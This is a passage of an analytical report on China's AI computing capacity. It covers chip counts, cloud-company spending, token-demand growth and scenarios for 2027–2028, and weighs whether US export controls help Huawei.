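Incompatible software is probably the hardest obstacle for a leading lab that wants to use small data centres. A small data centre may have a few hundred chips from a designer whose software hardly anyone uses. Writing and tuning kernels for those chips would take months, which isn't worth it for so little capacity. Old chips may also lack the memory for a large model. Kimi K3 would need at least 25 chips with 64 gigabytes each just to hold its weights, so it would have to run across several ordinary servers with slow links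 between them. The same chips could serve a small model quite well.

Many of China's data centres are in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, while most users are in the east. Distance hurts services that need an instant response, such as financial trading, but it shouldn't matter much for a language model. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Even if network equipment doubled that, a 50-step agent task would take only two seconds longer. Moving large amounts of data is a bigger problem, because long-distance network capacity costs money and some customers don't want their data to leave their own systems.

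Scheduling is difficult because customers usually need many chips in one place. Ten centres with 100 idle chips each can't replace a cluster of 1,000 for training a large model. Each could serve a copy of a smaller model, but the customer would have to find the centres, agree on terms with each owner and send requests to whichever centre had room.

Beijing has tried to connect supply and demand for computing power since February 2022, when it launched East Data, West Computing, a programme to move data-centre work to eight national hubs. In May 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to link public computing power, with common standards by 2026 and a basic national system by 2028. Reuters reported two months later that officials were also preparing a service to sell surplus capacity from different data centres. The draft plan of June 2026 also gives 2028 as the date for a connected network.

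The results so far look modest. More than a year after the ministry published its plan, poor coordination and scheduling were still leaving chips unused. A national platform could help with both problems by showing customers which chips are available and sending work to them. It can't give an old chip more memory or supply the kernels it lacks. Pooling is therefore most likely to help with small models and with jobs that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. It could indirectly help a lab like Moonshot if other customers moved such work off better chips.

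### What the cloud companies plan to spend

China's big cloud companies have more money for AI than they can easily spend on good chips. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than it had planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026, roughly half of it on AI processors.

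In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Its capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan (Sean, *Alibaba Cloud*, 2026), up 75 per cent from a year earlier (TechNode, *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*, 2026). It spent another 50.5 billion yuan in the following quarter, which brought the six-month total to the equivalent of nearly a third of the original three-year budget.

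Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 22 September that the company would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032 (China Daily, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, 2026). If half that power went to chips that draw as much as a 910C, Alibaba would need nearly 7 million of them.

Two months later, on 19 November, Wu told investors that Alibaba might have to lower the target. The US government had announced its rule on renting chips abroad three days earlier, and Wu said it would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. Caixin reports that he expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the coming year, down from 53 per cent in the latest quarter. Growth at the lower rates would raise quarterly cloud revenue from 61 billion yuan to between 79 and 88 billion in a year, compared with about 93 billion at 53 per cent.

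Wu hadn't cut the target yet, and Alibaba had reasons besides the rule to be careful. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, according to ifeng, and capital spending had already fallen by 25% from the previous quarter, before the rule existed. But Wu said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and he tied the possible cut to changes in government policy on computing power. In 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, he also said that total capital spending may fall somewhat while Alibaba invests more in domestic chips and their supply chain. He didn't cite a shortage of electricity in China as a reason.

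Alibaba hopes to fill the gap with its own processors. T-Head introduced the Zhenwu V900 in September and says it has three times the performance of its predecessor, the M890. Sean puts mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and cloud growth to return to 50 per cent or more in 2028. T-Head still has to compete with Huawei and other Chinese designers for the factories and memory these chips need.

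Accounts of the call differ on when spending will peak. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* says the company is moving past its heaviest investment, while 钛媒体 and ifeng report that Wu expected the heaviest phase in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The later date fits T-Head's chip schedule better.

Independent labs may not benefit much at first. Wu said T-Head's best chips would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to its closest partners. Moonshot might be one of those partners, since Alibaba is an investor in it. Alibaba plans to buy a wider range of chips for serving models, including chips from other Chinese designers, but it needs many of them itself. Its AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan, partly because serving users of its Qwen app had become more expensive.

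## How large the gap is and whether it is closing

Chinese companies have about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, counting the chips they rent abroad. Their total is growing, but the American total is growing faster.

### Counting the chips

Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025, designers had sold chips with the arithmetic power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Those shares of the total would give the United States about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Both figures are rough, partly because the shares also cover some of 2026.

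ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of 2.8 million because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
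| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and add up to 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's figure. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power is lower because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

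ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese labs would need to train and serve their models. Its author worked independently and got nearly the same total. The agreement gives the estimates some support, but ChinaTalk claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts inside China. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 1.5 million by November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has roughly 105,000, about 7 per cent as many.

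### Why arithmetic is a poor guide to serving

H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed understate the capacity of chips that are good at decode, such as the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

Counting the H20s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs by memory speed would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to about 3.5 million. The American total would change much less, since a B200 equals 2.3 to 2.4 H100s by either measure, so the American lead would shrink from about 8:1 to about 4:1. Memory speed is probably a better guide to how many answers each country's chips can generate, but a worse one to how fast they can process prompts or train models.

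Other differences work against China. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that combines arithmetic with memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The newest systems thus improved much more at serving than at arithmetic, and Chinese companies can't legally import them.

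Fast links between chips are a large part of the advantage. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Smugglers mostly bring eight-chip servers into China, so a smuggled B200 may serve far fewer users than the same chip in an American data centre.

Software can widen or narrow the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature. But in DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 950DT performed about twice as well in prefill as its rated arithmetic speed would suggest, though few other labs could tune a model and its software so closely to the chip.

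### The gap in new chips is widening

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. The gap is this large because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, it would make 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

China's total should grow by about half in 2026, from 2.8 million to 4.3 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers add about 255,000 if they still produce 29 per cent as much as Huawei, as in ChinaTalk's count. Licensed H200s add about 80,000, and smuggling adds another 312,000 if it continues at ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025. Huawei's output accounts for the rest of the 1.5 million increase. This assumes that the number of rented chips didn't change, although Chinese companies probably rented more before the November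 rule.

Nvidia's sales alone would raise the world total from 20 million to 43 million. China's share would then fall from 14 per cent to 10 per cent, and the large numbers of AI chips that Google and other American companies make would lower it further.

Huawei may narrow Nvidia's lead in memory by 2028, but not in arithmetic output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's arithmetic output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable memory would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

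The forecast is more encouraging for serving models in China than for training them. If it is right, China will produce much more of the memory that decode needs relative to Nvidia, while the gap in arithmetic will hardly change. China would still make less than a tenth as much memory for AI chips as Nvidia.

### What it would take to end the shortage

Chinese labs don't have to match American computing power to serve their users. They need capacity to grow faster than demand:

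*change in the shortage = growth in token demand ÷ (growth in chips × growth in tokens per chip)*

A result above 1 means the shortage gets worse, and one below 1 means it eases. China's token consumption recently grew nearly fourfold in six months, equivalent to almost sixteenfold a year. If the number of chips doubled in that year, each chip would have to produce about eight times as many tokens to keep up. If the number of chips grew by only 50%, each would have to produce nearly 11 times as many.

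If Chinese providers' chips increased by about a quarter in the first half of 2026, each chip handled about 3.2 times as many tokens by the end of those six months, or about ten times as many at an annual rate. Some of the increase may have come from filling idle chips or moving chips from training to serving, which a company can do only once.

DeepSeek's figures suggest another reason, which is that each chip can now serve far more tokens. In February 2025, its chips each handled about 4,950 tokens a second, including cached input. By December 2026, an Ascend 950DT could handle about 470,000, assuming 500 tokens of output per request as before. That is a 95-fold increase in 21 months, or about thirteenfold a year, even though the Ascend has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the earlier chips.

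But most of those tokens come from the cache and take little computation. Counting only new input and output, the increase was 5.6-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. Growth in token demand overstates growth in computing work for the same reason. If the cached share of input rises from 56 to 90 per cent, a sixteenfold increase in input requires only 3.6 times as much prefill work. A country whose users switch from chatbots to agents can therefore serve many more tokens without a proportional increase in chips.

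### Three cases for 2027 and 2028

The following cases start from the 4.3 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026:

| Assumption (H100-equivalents) | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production in 2027 | 0.7 million | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
| Chinese production in 2028 | 1.9 million | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| Rented chips lost under the November rule | 1 million | 0.5 million | None |
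| Smuggled chips per year | None | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Licensed H200s per year | None | None | 0.5 million |
| **Total at the end of 2027** | 4.0 million | 5.2 million | 7.3 million |
| **Total at the end of 2028** | 5.9 million | 7.7 million | 12.5 million |

In the pessimistic case, Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory and produces 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, whose output grows 2.5-fold a year. Worldwide AI chip sales have recently grown at that rate, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the middle case, Chinese production stays at its 2026 level for a year and then doubles. In the optimistic case, it doubles every year, and the American and Chinese governments both allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

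In the pessimistic case, demand keeps growing sixteenfold in 2027, then slows to the tenfold rate that Epoch AI estimates for the world. The other two cases assume tenfold growth in 2027 and fivefold in 2028. The gains in tokens per chip range from about DeepSeek's rate for new tokens to somewhat less than China's overall rate in early 2026.

| Case | Year | Demand | Chips | Tokens per chip | Change in the shortage |
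|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2027 | 16× | 0.93× | 3× | 5.7 |
| | 2028 | 10× | 1.48× | 3× | 2.3 |
| Middle | 2027 | 10× | 1.21× | 5× | 1.7 |
| | 2028 | 5× | 1.48× | 4× | 0.8 |
| Optimistic | 2027 | 10× | 1.70× | 8× | 0.7 |
| | 2028 | 5× | 1.71× | 5× | 0.6 |

In the middle case, providers that could just meet demand at the end of 2026 could meet about 60 per cent of demand a year later at the same prices. The shortage would ease in 2028 but still be worse than at the start. In the pessimistic case, Chinese companies would have slightly fewer chips at the end of 2027 than at the start of the year, because they would lose more rented chips than their factories could replace.

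Companies would raise prices and cut quotas until people used less, and some users would switch to smaller models, so demand would never actually reach six times capacity. The sixfold figure indicates how strong the pressure to make these changes would be.

Efficiency matters more than chip production in the short term, since a year's production adds only a fraction to the existing stock of chips. In the pessimistic case, if Chinese factories made twice as many chips, the figure for 2027 would fall from 5.7 to 4.9. If each chip's output grew fivefold instead of threefold, it would fall to 3.4.

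The model treats all H100-equivalents as equally useful for serving, does not account for old chips wearing out, and assumes that labs always use the same share of their chips for serving. A lab that lost its rented chips would probably move some of its domestic chips from serving to training, which would worsen the shortage for its users.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the export controls hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* reports his warning that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls continue. On this view, the controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, so Huawei can spend its profits on better chips, and its customers have to write the software that makes those chips useful.

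Huawei's sales support the first part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, puts Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Futurum expects China to catch up in AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and in the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2028.

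These revenue figures are hard to reconcile. If Futurum is right, Huawei earned nearly two thirds of its 2025 revenue in the last quarter and would sell much less per quarter in 2026. The two sources may count different products. Revenue also rises when prices do, as they did in 2026.

DeepSeek's software is better evidence. DeepSeek might not have made the trade with Huawei that Shan and Patel describe if it could have bought B200s. The resulting code is public, so other Chinese labs can use it, and it would remain useful to them even if the US lifted its export controls.

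Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't make enough chips, however many customers it has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The paper calls these assumptions very aggressive. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate by the think tank IFP, which expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

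If production is the limit, China has less computing power for each foreign chip it doesn't get, at least for now. IFP estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's B300, the ratio would fall below 4, and China's new supply would be about eight times as large as without American chips. The controls would backfire on this measure only if they made Chinese production eight times as high as it would otherwise be. A company that doubled its output every year would need three years to do that, and Nvidia would have better chips to sell by then.

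The gap is smaller when measured against the H200. IFP estimated in March that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million H200s, with about four times as much computing power as China could produce in 2026. That implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would make more than three times that, so a million H200s would roughly match Huawei's output for the year. The two estimates differ partly because half of the chips in Epoch AI's forecast are 950PRs, which don't need scarce high-bandwidth memory.

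Huang's side can answer that production limits can rise, as Huawei's heavy spending on chipmaking equipment suggests. Huawei also doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output, since its first task is to supply China. If Chinese memory makers succeed by 2028, a protected market will have helped fund their success.

Supporters of the export controls can reply that China was trying to replace Nvidia anyway, since Beijing held back imports even when Washington allowed them. They can also accept that Huawei will improve and still consider the policy a success if American companies grow faster, because the aim is to widen the gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as one half of a strategy. The other half is to expand computing power in the United States and allied countries.

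Huang and supporters of strict controls often argue about different controls. Huang wants to sell finished chips, but the limits on Chinese chip production come mainly from controls on memory and factory equipment. The US government could keep those controls while letting Nvidia sell more chips to China. If Beijing allowed the purchases, they would immediately give Chinese labs more computing power and take some of Huawei's customers. Supporters of strict controls object to the added computing power, while Huang emphasises the effect on Huawei.

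### Where the 2027 budgets are going

An early test of both arguments is how much of their 2027 budgets Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move from Nvidia to domestic suppliers. According to a Reuters report of 2 December 2026, published by AsiaOne and based on four people familiar with the matter, the companies hadn't decided and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the November rule.

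If Tencent loses all access to Nvidia chips, it would move most of its Nvidia budget elsewhere, rather than at most half. Huawei should remain its largest Chinese supplier, though more money may go to Enflame, a chip designer that Tencent backs. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas and will now spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance intends to spend more on its own chip designs while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon.

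This fits Huang's argument. A new American restriction is sending large amounts of money to Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and two of the three companies are using it to build up chip designers they own. If those designers' chips succeed, the companies may never return to Nvidia for the work they moved.

Chinese factories already can't meet demand for chips, and three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. One of them expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, and Alibaba has warned that it may lower its long-term data-centre target. If domestic chips could readily replace foreign ones, these companies could spend the same money at home.

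On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China." Tencent had good reason to complain about the rule, but Lau admitted the harm even though the company also had reason to reassure investors. He didn't say how long the setback would last.

Money shifted to Chinese chips will buy less compute. With half its planned budget, Tencent could buy 60,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, which would do the work of about 22,000 Nvidia B200s. The same money would pay for about 55,000 B200s at $40,000 each. Tencent would also have to compete with DeepSeek and others for the Huawei chips.

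For 2027, the report supports the advocates of export controls, because spending is moving to domestic suppliers faster than those suppliers can increase production. It doesn't show what will happen after that. Part of the slowdown may have other causes, such as Alibaba's negative cash flow, and the plans the sources described could change if Washington grants licences. The orders could also help Chinese chip designers and memory makers finance new production lines, but most of the chips from those lines would arrive in 2028 or later.
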